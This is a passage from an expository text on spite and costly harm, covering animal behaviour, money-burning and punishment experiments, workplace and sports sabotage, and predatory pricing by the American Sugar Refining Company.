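Fig wasps gain from fighting almost immediately. In longer-lived animals, the benefit may come much later or go to the attacker's young. Moorhen parents punish chicks that keep demanding food, which harms those chicks and takes effort but presumably benefits the parents' other chicks. Foster and colleagues don't count this as spite under Hamilton's definition, because the parents' total reproduction rises.

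Spite is easier to identify in sterile insects because they cannot gain later reproduction by harming a competitor. But they also have no reproduction to lose, so the clearest cases of spite are often those in which the act barely reduces the actor's own reproduction. *Copidosoma* soldiers are an exception if becoming a sterile soldier counts as part of the act.

Genetic tests could show whether victims are less related to their attackers than average. Foster and colleagues expect this difference to be very small when animals attack nonkin in a large population, because nonkin are close to the population average. Selection for spite could then matter only if an actor could harm many others with little loss to its own reproduction. They suggest that an animal with a chronic infection might do this by spreading it, since the disease has already reduced its chances of reproducing.

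Greenbeards can produce much stronger negative relatedness, but a successful one usually leaves no noncarriers to observe.

Most of the experiments measured attacks or deaths over minutes or hours, but spite is defined by its effects on lifetime reproduction. A direct test in *Copidosoma* would compare otherwise similar broods with and without early soldiers and count the offspring that the surviving males and females later produced.

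## Experiments on people and chimpanzees who can destroy another's payoff

Economics experiments measure people's payoffs over an hour or two, not their lifetime fitness, so they can test for costly harm and malice but not for spite in the evolutionary sense.

The most direct design is the money-burning game. Each participant receives some money and may give up part of it to destroy part of a stranger's. Nobody gets the destroyed money, so a person who cares only about their own payoff should never burn any.

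Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, ran the game at Warwick University with 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four. Screens kept the participants from seeing each other, and they left one at a time. They first built up money by betting. Two members of each group, picked by the alphabetical order of their surnames, could bet more in each round and then received a gift. These two had about £11 on average when the burning began, and the other two had about £6. All four then decided simultaneously how much of the others' money to destroy, paying between 2 and 25 pence for each pound destroyed.

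Almost two thirds of the participants (62.5 percent) burned other people's money, and the average participant lost 48.7 percent of their earnings. The researchers had expected a price of 25 pence to stop most of the burning. It reduced the average amount destroyed from about £5.60 to £3.10, but people were no less likely to burn something.

Participants probably had reasons other than malice for most of this destruction. Those who had received no gift destroyed gift money far more readily than money won by betting. Those who had received gifts did the opposite, and Zizzo and Oswald think they were retaliating in advance. One of them expected the others to attack and wrote, "So I fried them first." Nearly all the rich participants had received a gift, so it is hard to separate resentment of gifts from resentment of wealth. Confusion explains little of the destruction. When the researchers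 explained the rules again aloud, the share of participants who destroyed money fell from 67 to 58 percent among those who seemed to understand the game, but the total amount destroyed went up.

### When nobody can tell who did it

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove unfairness as a motive. They put 40 students at Tilburg University into fixed pairs and paid them to rate magazine advertisements. Both members of a pair could expect to earn the same. After every round, each could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's earnings. Doing so was free, so the experiment tests for a spiteful preference but not for costly harm.

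In the open version of the experiment, students saw exactly how much of their money their partner had destroyed. In the hidden version, they also faced random losses of up to €1.60, so they usually couldn't tell how much of the loss their partner had caused. Students destroyed money in 39.4 percent of decisions in the hidden version and 8.5 percent in the open version. In the open version, destruction declined after the early rounds and then rose sharply in the last one, when the partner could no longer respond. This suggests that students had held back more from fear of retaliation than from kindness.

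With only 20 pairs, the exact percentages are unreliable. Some students may also have attacked to finish ahead of their partner, or to retaliate for an attack they expected.

Hiding can make people more willing to harm others even when they have no retaliation to fear. *The moral costs of nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009) describes a one-round game in which players could pay to destroy another player's money. They did so significantly more often when chance might have wiped out the money anyway. Victims had no later round in which to retaliate, so the players probably just felt less responsible. Something similar may happen in groups. *Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlikova and colleagues, 2024) reports that people were more willing to harm others at their own expense when they decided in a group context.

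### Herders with poor and better pasture

If competition for resources encourages spite, people who live with scarcity might destroy more of other people's money. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013), in *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation*, tested this with 120 herders in southern Namibia. Half lived where the land produced 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare, and half where it produced less than 100. The difference came mainly from the soil, and the two groups shared a language, a religion and a way of life, so scarcity is a reasonable explanation for differences in their behavior.

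In a single round, each herder received 10 Namibian dollars and could pay 1 to destroy 5 of an anonymous partner's. Forty percent did so in the poor area and 23 percent in the better one, a difference that is only just statistically significant.

The researchers also asked the herders what they expected their partner to do. Of those who expected to lose money, 81 percent burned their partner's money, which could be retaliation in advance. Herders who expected no attack are a better test of malice, because they had nothing to retaliate against. In this group, 22 percent burned money in the poor area and 7 percent in the better one. That is about ten people and three people, so the comparison is fragile. The herders also stated their expectations after deciding whether to burn money, so some may have claimed to expect an attack to excuse their own.

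Scarcity did not make people less helpful in general. In a second game, where contributions benefited a group of three, herders in both areas gave a little under half of their money. Evidently, someone who helps when helping creates something can still harm another person when the only choice is whether to destroy.

The result fits the idea that competition encourages harm, but it doesn't test the models of local competition. Those models concern how far competition is confined to neighbors. Herders in both areas shared pasture with their neighbors, but the areas differed in how much pasture they had.

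### Bonuses earned with a language model

In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would give up money to destroy the earnings of workers who had used a language model. They paid workers to count emojis in five pictures, with a bonus of 20 pence for each correct count. Some workers could look up a language model's answer, which was always right. Another 491 people, representative of the UK population, then received 40 pence each and could spend it on destroying the workers' bonuses. Each penny they spent destroyed five pence of bonus.

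Participants destroyed about 10 percent of the bonuses of workers who didn't use the language model, whether or not those workers had access to it. The share destroyed rose with each task for which a worker used the model, from 14 percent for one task to 36 percent for all five.

All the workers in this comparison had perfect scores and the same £1 bonus, so the rise from 10 to 36 percent must be a response to how they earned the bonus. Niszczota and Grützner reasonably interpret the rise as punishment of undeserved gain. Participants also destroyed more of a worker's bonus when they rated that worker as lazy. Envy of the workers' total pay seems an unlikely motive, since a worker could earn at most £2 and the participants judging them started with £2.65.

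Only the first 10 percent could be spite, and even that is uncertain because each person made 13 decisions about different kinds of workers, which may have suggested that they should destroy something at least sometimes. The punishment also couldn't reform anyone, because the workers had already finished.

Participants seemed to doubt workers who merely said they hadn't used the language model. These workers lost 11.5 percent of their bonus, compared with 9.7 percent when participants knew that a worker hadn't used it. The difference is small but statistically significant.

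### Small stakes and experimenter demand

The table compares the main results. The last column mixes different measures, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Experiment | Price of destroying 1 unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warwick, unequal wealth | 0.02–0.25 | 62.5% of people destroyed money |
| Tilburg, hidden | Free | Money destroyed in 39.4% of decisions |
| Tilburg, open | Free | Money destroyed in 8.5% of decisions |
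| Namibia, poor pasture | 0.20 | 40% of people destroyed money |
| Namibia, better pasture | 0.20 | 23% of people destroyed money |
| UK, worker had no language model | 0.20 | 10% of bonus destroyed |
| UK, worker used it on every task | 0.20 | 36% of bonus destroyed |

Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, combined 95 studies of money-burning games and other games such as feuds and contests, with 24,086 participants in total. On average, people destroyed money in about 30 percent of the cases where they could. In the money-burning games, charging people to destroy money made destruction about 6 percentage points less frequent.

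In the bargaining model, people burn another person's money whenever their spite weight is above the price of destroying each dollar. A herder who paid 1 dollar to destroy 5, without expecting an attack, therefore behaved like someone with a spite weight of at least 0.2. If two such people bargained, the range of deals that both preferred to a fight would be at least a third narrower than for selfish people.

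But a fixed spite weight doesn't explain the Warwick results well. If weights varied from person to person, fewer people should have burned money at 25 pence per pound than at 2 pence, but the share hardly changed. All the prices in the table are also below 1, so burning money always improves the burner's position relative to the victim. To separate a wish to hurt from a wish to be ahead, researchers would have to charge the burner more than the victim loses, because someone who cared only about being ahead would then stop.

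The sums were also small. A herder who burned money gave up a fortieth of a day's wage, and in the UK it cost only 20 pence to destroy a whole bonus. People may act on a mild dislike when it costs so little and ignore it when more money is at stake. Zizzo and Oswald point out that people behave much the same in the ultimatum game when the sums are larger. That is some reason to think the same would be true of burning, but it isn't a direct test.

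Experimenter demand is a more serious problem. If destroying money is the only thing people can do, they may feel that they are supposed to do it. This may be why Watson and colleagues found more altruism than harm when people could also help. Abbink and Sadrieh tried to avoid this pressure by making the advertisements the main task. Prediger and colleagues accept that demand may have increased burning in their experiment, but see no reason why it would have increased it more in one area than in the other. The same argument applies to the comparison between workers who did and didn't use a language model. Differences between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than the overall share of people who burn money.

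Karakostas and colleagues found more destruction in field experiments than in laboratories, by about 15 percentage points, and no sign that journals favor studies with more destruction. The higher rate in the field suggests that laboratories don't exaggerate destruction. It does less to rule out that people destroy payoffs because they think the experimenter expects it, since the field experiments usually offered people the same artificial choice.

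### Punishing generous contributors

People also harm others who have just done them a favor. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports an experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities, who played in groups of four for ten rounds. Each round, every student received 20 tokens and could put any number into a shared project, which paid each member 0.4 tokens for every token contributed. A contributor therefore lost 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, while the group gained overall. In one version, students could then spend tokens to punish each other, and each token spent took three from the victim. Victims did not learn who had punished them.

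Students in every city punished people who had contributed less than they had. In some cities they also punished people who had contributed as much or more, which the researchers call antisocial punishment. It was rarest in Boston and Melbourne, and most common in Muscat and Athens.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
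| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Across the 16 cities, contributions were lower where antisocial punishment was more common (a rank correlation of −0.90). Lower contributions also reduce the punishers' own earnings, since they get 0.4 tokens from every token that someone else contributes.

Herrmann and colleagues consider revenge a likely motive in most cities. Generous contributors are the people most likely to punish free riders, so a free rider who has lost tokens may strike back at them without knowing exactly who was responsible. In seven cities, students who had lost more tokens to punishment in one round clearly did more antisocial punishing in the next. The effect was weak or absent in the other nine.

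Another possible motive is status. Punishing costs one token and takes three from the victim, so the punisher gains two tokens relative to that person. But the punisher gains nothing relative to the average of the other three group members, because that average also falls by one. This is the break-even point in the small-population model. Generous contributors are also a strange target for someone seeking status, since they have kept fewer tokens and are already behind. Status would better explain attacks on equal contributors, or attacks by people who enjoy dominating others.

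Spite remains a possible explanation, and *Explaining Antisocial Punishment* notes that such findings have led some researchers to reconsider whether people tend toward it. Herrmann and colleagues list other motives. Low contributors may resent people who make them look bad, or dislike anyone who behaves differently from the rest. Some may even have hoped to raise contributions. In most cities, students punished the most generous people less than those who had given only slightly more than the students themselves had, which is more consistent with trying to raise contributions than with malice.

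Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. If simple malice were the main cause, it would have to vary a great deal between student populations. A game with a single round of contributions and punishment would help test whether malice is the cause, because nobody would have an earlier punishment to avenge.

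### Chimpanzees and the collapsing table

Jensen and colleagues gave chimpanzees a rope they could pull to collapse a table, sending the food on it out of every animal's reach. When a chimpanzee in another cage stole the food by sliding the table away, the victim collapsed the table 50 percent of the time, according to Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed*.

Kenneally reports in *Simian crime and punishment* that chimpanzees also collapsed the table about 30 percent of the time when they could see food but not reach it. The rate was about the same whether or not another chimpanzee was eating the food. This is the best evidence against spite in the experiment, because spiteful chimpanzees should have pulled the rope more often when another was eating. This behavior looks more like frustration, though the increase after a theft does look like revenge.

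Revenge required only the effort of pulling, because the victim had already lost the food. Chimpanzees almost never collapsed the table while they were eating from it themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would sacrifice food to get back at a thief.

*In spite of ourselves* (Max Planck Society, 2006) describes an earlier experiment by Jensen's team in which a chimpanzee could pull a rope to send food either to another chimpanzee or to an empty room, but got nothing itself either way. A spiteful chimpanzee would have favored the empty room, and a generous one would have favored its neighbor, but the chimpanzees showed neither preference.

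Chimpanzees' restraint doesn't seem to come from ignoring each other. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment* describes a test in which low-ranking animals went for food that a dominant rival couldn't see, so they do compete when they can get the food themselves. They also seem to punish only on their own behalf. According to *Human and nonhuman norms*, researchers have not been able to get chimpanzees to collapse a tray when a thief had stolen from another chimpanzee. By contrast, the people who destroyed the bonuses of language model users had lost nothing to them.

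### Laboratory markets

A person can also reduce a rival's payoff without choosing to destroy anything. In the model of firms that copy whoever earned most, output rises until profits reach zero, although no firm wants to hurt another. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1999) tested this in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*. Participants played firms that chose how much to produce, and different groups were given different information. Output moved toward the zero-profit level when participants saw their rivals' output and profits, and away from it when they learned more about demand and costs.

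Imitation should produce this pattern, because nobody can copy the most successful firm without knowing which one it is. A malicious participant, who cares only about beating the other firm, doesn't need that information. In the two-firm market described earlier, such a participant would make 45 units whatever the other firm did, and could work this out from demand and costs alone. Learning about demand and costs should therefore have made malicious participants more destructive, but the markets became less competitive.

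Seeing a rival's profits might still make people want to beat that rival. *Imitation* (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, 2007), another laboratory study, came closer to separating the two explanations. Some participants saw the results of their direct competitors, while others saw the results of people in the same position in different markets. Output was higher among those who saw their direct competitors' results.

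Theories of imitation predict this difference. Within a single market, copying the most profitable firm means producing more. When firms are compared across markets, the most profitable one may be in a market where every firm produced less, and copying it raises the profits of one's own rivals. Participants were also more likely to copy a more successful choice when its advantage was larger.

Rivalry could also explain some of this, since people who see their competitors' profits have someone to beat, and a larger gap might bother them more. An experiment could replace the competitors with computer players whose profits go to nobody, so that people could still imitate them but would harm no one. If output stayed just as high, malice could not be the reason for it.

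## Sabotage in promotion contests, laboratory tournaments and sport

When a company promotes the best salesperson on a team, the winner only has to sell more than the others, not reach a particular amount. Economists call this a rank-order tournament. An employee who spoils a colleague's work may win a promotion, whereas people who burned a stranger's money in the experiments above earned nothing by it.

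Firms have good reasons to pay by rank. A manager can often tell who did best without being able to measure how much each person produced, and a bad year for the whole business doesn't change anyone's rank. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, showed that workers who don't mind risk can be as productive under pay by rank as under pay by output. But Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that basing pay on comparisons gives workers a reason to be uncooperative, and that smaller pay differences weaken this incentive.

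*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) reviews what economists have since learned. One of its examples is Microsoft, which ranked employees against each other for some years. An engineer there reported that people withheld information from colleagues to keep them from getting ahead.

Chowdhury and Gürtler distinguish sabotage from the nastiness of money-burning games because the saboteur expects to gain from it. Sabotage takes time and risks punishment, but a better chance at the prize can more than make up for that. The motive is simply selfish, and someone who wished their colleagues well could still be tempted.

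### Two workers and a prize

Suppose two equally able workers compete, and the winner receives W more than the loser. Each chooses an amount of effort, e, which raises their own output, and an amount of sabotage, s, which lowers the other's. Luck also affects output. A unit of effort increases a worker's lead by the same amount as a unit of sabotage.

Let g be the increase in a worker's chance of winning from one more unit of lead. That unit is worth gW. If effort costs ae²/2 and sabotage costs bs²/2, one more unit of each costs ae and bs. Workers keep adding both until the extra cost equals the extra benefit, so

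e = gW/a and s = gW/b.

Both rise in proportion to the prize gap. The two workers' sabotage cancels out, so each still wins half the time, but if only one stopped sabotaging, that worker would win less often.

The table uses the costs and the range of luck from an experiment described below, so e = 7W/24 and s = W/12. In the table, a unit of output is worth 1 to the firm.

| Prize gap (W) | Effort | Sabotage | Output per worker | Cost to each worker | Output minus cost |
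|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11.7 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| 80 | 23.3 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 120 | 35 | 10 | 25 | 22.5 | 2.5 |

If sabotage were impossible, the best gap would be 120, and workers would supply 35 units of effort. As Lazear and Rosen's result implies, they would supply the same effort if the firm paid them 1 for each unit of output. When sabotage is possible, the best gap is only about 67. The smaller gap reduces sabotage to 5.6, but it also reduces effort to 19.

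### More rivals, and stronger ones

Effort improves a worker's position against every rival, but sabotaging one rival helps only against that one. Chowdhury and Gürtler credit the economist Kai Konrad with concluding that larger contests should see less sabotage. If N contestants are equally able, the others split the victim's lost chance of winning equally, so the saboteur gets only 1/(N − 1) of it. The same fraction limits harm to random opponents in the small-population models.

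In the example with a gap of 120, suppose there are four workers instead of two and the cost of sabotage depends on its total amount. Each worker's sabotage then falls from 10 to 3.3, while effort stays at 35.

There is little direct evidence for this prediction. One experiment found that the number of contestants made no difference, but each act of sabotage in that experiment reduced every rival's output at once. No bystanders shared the benefit, so the dilution argument didn't apply.

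Contestants should also sabotage mainly the ablest rivals. If one rival is likely to beat all the others, only the comparison with that rival matters, so hurting anyone else achieves nothing. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment with three contestants in which those who led before the final round suffered more sabotage. Expecting this, contestants also worked less in the early rounds. In theory, the most talented people may refuse to enter. Male bowerbirds, which wreck each other's bowers, do more damage to bowers that experimenters have decorated with unusually many berries.

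Contestants can target the weak instead of the strong when everyone except the person in last place gets a prize, because the easiest way to avoid last place may be to push down someone who is already close to it.

### Laboratory tournaments

Saboteurs usually hide what they do, so much of the evidence comes from laboratories. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, recruited 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt and put most of them into groups of one employer and three workers for 30 rounds. In each round, the employer chose the total pay and the gap between the winner's pay and everyone else's. Each worker then chose a level of effort and a level of sabotage, both of which cost the worker money. Sabotage reduced the output of both other workers.

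Effort and sabotage rose with the prize gap, as Lazear's theory predicts, but less steeply than they would have if everyone had cared only about money.

| Change for each extra unit of prize gap | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.292 | 0.110 |
| Sabotage | 0.083 | 0.041 |
| Output per worker | 0.125 | 0.030 |

In the basic version of the experiment, average effort was 24.9 when all three workers received the same pay and 37.9 when they competed for a prize. Average output rose only from 13.6 to 16.0, because sabotage almost doubled and each worker had two rivals. The employers chose the pay schemes, so the groups being compared may differ in other ways.

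When pay was equal, sabotage still averaged 5.7, compared with 11.0 when there was a prize, although a worker could gain no money by it. Some workers may have acted out of malice. Others may have wanted to punish the employer, whose earnings sabotage also reduced, or to have the highest output for its own sake, since everyone could see the results. Some of the students also probably did not think of sabotage as an attack, because the instructions called effort and sabotage only "A" and "B". When Harbring and Irlenbusch used the word "sabotage" and described the group as a workplace, the average under equal pay dropped to 2.3.

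Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, studied a subtler kind of sabotage using a real task. In groups of eight, 160 students spent 30 minutes printing letters and putting them into hand-addressed envelopes. The students then counted each other's envelopes and rated their quality. A postal worker later counted the envelopes independently and judged whether each could be delivered.

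All the students earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. In some sessions, the most productive one also received a $25 bonus. In half of these sessions, a supervisor's assessment alone decided who won. In the rest, the students' assessments of one another also counted, so each student could improve their own chances by underrating everyone else.

| Pay scheme | Envelopes made | Adjusted for quality by postal worker | Adjusted for quality by other students |
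|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Bonus, supervisor's assessment only | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Bonus, other students' assessments count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The bonus raised output only when rivals could not influence who won. When they could, students made fewer envelopes than with no bonus. Most of this loss seems to come from students expecting sabotage, since the sabotage itself did not alter the envelopes. Only 60 percent of students in these sessions expected an accurate count, and those who did made more and better envelopes. However, the students stated their expectations at the end, so some who had done badly may have been making excuses.

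Students mostly lowered the quality ratings, which is easier to justify than reporting a false count. But nine times in these sessions, a student reported that a rival had produced nothing. Those who had made more envelopes than the student judging them lost the most, which fits the prediction that people sabotage their most able rivals.

The sessions without a bonus are good evidence that the prize caused most of this. In half of them, students could cut each other's pay at no cost to themselves, yet they rated each other slightly more generously than the postal worker did. This differs from the money-burning games, perhaps because the students had a real task and harming someone meant lying about their work.

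When only the supervisor's assessment counted toward the bonus, students still underrated each other by about one envelope, even though this couldn't earn them money. Carpenter and colleagues attribute this to an emotional reaction to competing, which they estimate accounts for 47 percent of the sabotage in the sessions where underrating could pay. That estimate is shaky, because the underrating it relies on is only marginally significant and the reaction might be stronger or weaker when there is money to gain from underrating.

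### Wanting to win for its own sake

Some people will spend money to improve their rank even when no prize depends on it. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment by Charness and colleagues in which everyone received fixed pay. People worked harder when they learned how they ranked. When they could also spend money to damage others' performance, some did, and overall effort fell.

A wish to win could also explain why people in laboratory contests sometimes spend more than the prize justifies. It adds to the value of winning, which has the same effect as a larger W. In the two-worker example, someone who valued winning itself at 40 would respond to a gap of 80 as if it were 120, with 50% more effort and 50% more sabotage.

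But it can't be the whole explanation, because people in Hörisch and Kirchkamp's war-of-attrition experiments gave up too early. Researchers could distinguish malice from a wish to win by letting people in a two-person contest either add a point to their own score or take one from their rival's, at the same price. Someone who only wanted to win would have no preference, while a malicious person would take the rival's point.

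### Football after the three-point rule

There is little evidence of sabotage from workplaces. In Drago and Garvey's survey of Australian employees, people helped each other less when promotion mattered more. But refusing to help is milder than sabotage, and the survey relied on employees' reports about their colleagues. Sport provides better records because referees write down fouls.

In 1995, Spanish football's top division raised the reward for a win from two points to three and kept a draw at one. Football's authorities wanted to encourage attacking play. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Garicano and Palacios-Huerta compared how teams played in the league and in another competition where the rewards hadn't changed. Under the new rule, teams fielded more attackers but also more defenders, and they committed more fouls. The number of goals didn't change.

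Teams also became more cautious when ahead, which makes sense because conceding an equalizer now lost them two points instead of one. Another study of the same change found that teams in the lead became more likely to have a player sent off.

The comparison with the other competition makes it unlikely that football was simply getting rougher, but it is less clear how much of the response was sabotage. Fielding another defender is a legal and ordinary way to protect a lead, so the fouls are stronger evidence of sabotage.

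### Judo after a free first penalty

A 2009 change in judo's rules reduced the penalty for sabotage without making victory more valuable. Referees penalize fighters who avoid fighting or illegally block an opponent's attack, for example by kicking away a grip. Before the change, a fighter's first penalty gave the opponent the lowest score. Afterward, it brought only a warning, while later penalties gave the opponent the same scores as before.

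Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012), in *Sabotage in tournaments*, compared all 1,422 fights at the world championships of 2007 and 2009.

| | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters with no penalty | 66.3% | 42.3% |
| Fighters with two or more penalties | 10.0% | 30.3% |
| Average penalties per fighter | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Average time to first penalty | 139 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Fights decided by penalties | 10.6% | 17.3% |

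Penalties had been falling between 2003 and 2007, so the increase doesn't continue an earlier trend. The rise in second and third penalties is more surprising, because their consequences were no lighter than before. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that fighters used the consequence-free penalty early and then found they needed more.

Referees may also have become more willing to give a first penalty once it no longer affected the score, which would raise the number of penalties without any change in how people fought. The new rules also abolished the lowest score for attacks as well as for penalties, so attacking became slightly less rewarding. Both changes make it harder to say how much of the increase came from the lighter punishment for sabotage.

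Fighters committed more offenses against highly ranked opponents, and highly ranked fighters committed slightly fewer themselves. A likely reason is that a weaker fighter has less chance of scoring with a proper attack and has more attacks to stop. Fighters can't have been singling out the most dangerous of several rivals, because each fight has only two people.

### Handicap races

Lazear and Rosen recommended handicapping when employers know each worker's ability, so that people of different ability can compete productively. The two-worker model explains why this should encourage effort. If one worker starts 60 units ahead, a close result is less likely, and another unit of lead adds half as much to either worker's chance of winning as it would in an even contest. Both workers therefore supply half as much effort and half as much sabotage. A handicap that restores equality increases sabotage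 as well as effort.

Brown and Chowdhury (2016), in *The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action*, studied interference in 19,635 British horse races from 2011 and 2012. About 60 percent were handicap races, in which better horses carry more weight. Officials recorded 1,099 cases of interference, such as one horse bumping another or forcing it off its line. Interference was substantially more likely in handicap races and especially common where the betting odds were close. Horses whose jockeys interfered finished, on average, 1.43 places higher than expected from the odds.

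Horses in a close race also run nearer together, so they collide more often by accident. Brown and Chowdhury therefore rely on the officials to separate accidents from offenses. Their example is a jockey banned for two days for careless riding because he let his horse drift to the right. That sounds more like negligence than a plan to hurt a rival. Even so, jockeys might take less care to avoid a collision when they have more to gain by holding their line.

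### What organizations can do

The most obvious remedy is to reduce the prize gap. Employers in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment seemed to understand this. They chose a tournament in about 85 percent of cases when sabotage was impossible, but only 59 percent when it was possible. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work*, a theoretical paper, argues that a firm can benefit from promising all members of a team the same pay even when their abilities differ, because no one then has a reason to undermine a teammate. The fixed-pay experiments suggest that equal pay works better if the firm also stops publishing rankings.

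Employers can also get effort without a large pay gap. Workers in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment worked harder when total pay was higher, whatever the gap, but did not sabotage each other more. When employers and workers could message each other, many groups settled on high, equal pay. Average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 4.4, and average output rose from 15.4 to 34.7. The extra effort and restraint disappeared in the last round, so they probably depended on people expecting to keep working together.

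The envelope experiment strongly supports taking the judging away from rivals. The two kinds of bonus session differed only in whether the other students' assessments counted, and output adjusted for quality was 28 percent higher when they didn't count. But this remedy prevents only sabotage carried out through the judging. For example, a supervisor who sees only the finished work won't know that someone withheld information a colleague needed.

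Monitoring and penalties directly make sabotage less worthwhile. The judo results suggest that even a small penalty for a first offense can reduce it. Chowdhury and Gürtler add that an organization that takes a prize away from a cheat should give it to someone else. The chance of receiving that prize gives honest contestants another reason to stay honest. Firms can also let outsiders apply for a promotion. An employee can outperform an outside candidate by working harder, but can't easily sabotage one.

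Hiding the standings until a contest ends makes it harder to single out the leader for sabotage. In the experiment with three contestants, people worked harder in early rounds when nobody could see who was ahead. Hiding the standings is less useful in repeated contests, because contestants can tell from past wins who is strongest.

Victims who know who sabotaged them can retaliate. People in laboratory contests do, and the threat of retaliation deters some sabotage. However, Vandegrift and Yavas (2010) found that people who faced the same rival repeatedly used sabotage less often but more heavily. Chowdhury and Gürtler also describe an experiment that allowed counter-retaliation, and the damage escalated.

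Reducing sabotage doesn't always benefit everyone else. If employees compete for a promotion by flattering or bribing their boss, their effort produces nothing useful, and the fear of sabotage may discourage it. A politician who exposes a rival's lie is also trying to damage a competitor, but doing so may help voters make a better choice.

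## Court cases and market data on firms that harm their rivals

A firm that harms a competitor usually expects to make money from it, just as an employee who sabotages a coworker expects a better chance of promotion. The attack is costly harm only if the attacking firm is still poorer after all its later gains are counted.

In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a firm can profit from harming rivals that stay in business. The firm raises their costs, perhaps by buying up a scarce ingredient or lobbying for a rule that is harder for them to follow. The rivals then produce less, and the market price rises. The firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

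In the two-firm market from the section on small populations, the price is 100 minus combined output and each unit costs 10 to make. Firm A does something that raises firm B's cost to 22 per unit and may also raise its own. Each firm then chooses its most profitable output given the other's.

| Increase in A's cost per unit | Increase in price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 900 | 900 |
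| 0 | 4 | 1,156 | 484 |
| 3 | 5 | 1,024 | 529 |
| 6 | 6 | 900 | 576 |
| 9 | 7 | 784 | 625 |
| 12 | 8 | 676 | 676 |

The attack is profitable for A if it raises A's own cost by less than 6. If the increase is between 6 and 12, A loses money but B loses more, so the attack is costly harm that still leaves A ahead of B.

In 1986, Salop and the law professor Thomas Krattenmaker applied the idea to contracts in which a firm pays suppliers not to serve its rivals. They proposed that courts ask whether such a contract raises rivals' costs and, if so, whether this gives the firm the power to raise its own price.

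A firm can profit immediately from raising its rivals' costs. Predatory pricing takes longer to become profitable, because the firm sells at a loss to drive out or weaken its rivals and has to recover the money later by charging more or buying those rivals cheaply.

### Whether predatory pricing can pay

In 1958, the economist John McGee examined the record of the government's case against Standard Oil and found little evidence that the company had ruined its competitors by selling below cost, as had long been claimed. He also argued that this tactic would have made no sense, because a firm with most of the market loses money on far more sales than its victim does and would do better to buy the victim.

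Economists of the Chicago School added that the high prices needed to recover the losses from a price war would attract new competitors. Scott Morton (1996), in *Entry and Predation*, notes that a cartel would also face the problem of dividing the losses among its members. On this view, a price war is probably ordinary competition.

Later economists gave two main replies. One, the "long purse" argument, is that a firm with more cash can outlast a rival whose business is sound if banks won't lend to the rival while it is losing money.

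The other is reputation. Suppose a company has shops in 20 towns and faces a new competitor in each, one after another. In the last town, it has nobody left to frighten, so it won't start a price war. Everyone knows this, so a price war in the second-to-last town wouldn't frighten anyone either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the company never starts a price war. But if competitors suspect that the company might always fight, even a company that dislikes price wars can gain by fighting the early competitors to deter later ones. Similarly, a party wrongly believed to be spiteful can win concessions in bargaining.

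### The sugar trust's price wars

*Predation and its rate of return* (Genesove and Mullin, 2006) tested these ideas on the American Sugar Refining Company. The company's predecessor, the Sugar Trust, formed in 1887 from 18 firms with 80 percent of the industry's capacity. The price of refined sugar soon rose 16 percent. New refineries opened, and the company fought price wars against the largest of them from 1889 to 1892 and from 1898 to 1900.

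Sugar is a good test because the cost of refining it is simple to calculate. A hundred pounds of refined sugar took about 107.5 pounds of raw sugar and, according to testimony and audits, about 26 cents of other expenses. The price of refined sugar stayed below this combined cost for weeks at a time. The economist Richard Zerbe had concluded from yearly averages that the company merely returned to competitive prices. Genesove and Mullin used weekly prices, which show losses that don't appear in the yearly averages. They also argue that a firm with nearly 80 percent of capacity would not price at cost under ordinary competition.

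The company paused the price war in the summer of 1899, when people bought more sugar for canning fruit. Its rivals were already near capacity but it could still expand its sales, so low prices would have hurt it more than usual. Genesove and Mullin calculate that the company was giving up about $4 for every $1 it took from the new entrants, both when it paused the war and when it resumed.

They estimate that the second war reduced the company's profits by $21.1 million. When it ended, the company's president gained control of three competing refineries in return for paying their owners about $424,000 a year. Without the war, those refineries might have earned $4.5 million a year if prices stayed high, or $1.4 million a year under strong competition. The difference between those earnings and the payments was equivalent to a yearly return of between 4.4 and 19.3 percent on the company's losses.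 A return of 4.4 percent wouldn't justify the war by itself, though the war may also have discouraged later entrants.

Fighting a rival first can lower the price of buying it, which partly answers McGee's objection that buying may be cheaper than fighting. In 1891, the company's president secretly bought 45 percent of the refinery that had set off the first price war. The war resumed that autumn, and three other Philadelphia refiners, unaware of the deal, sold out the next year. Genesove and Mullin estimate the return on that war at 19.5 percent.

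They think reputation explains the low purchase prices better than the long purse does, because they found no sign that creditors were pressing the refiners. The secret deal is good evidence that the company wanted to influence what its rivals believed. But most of the entrants made money overall, so the company's reputation can't have made entry a hopeless investment.

### Price wars against new shipping lines

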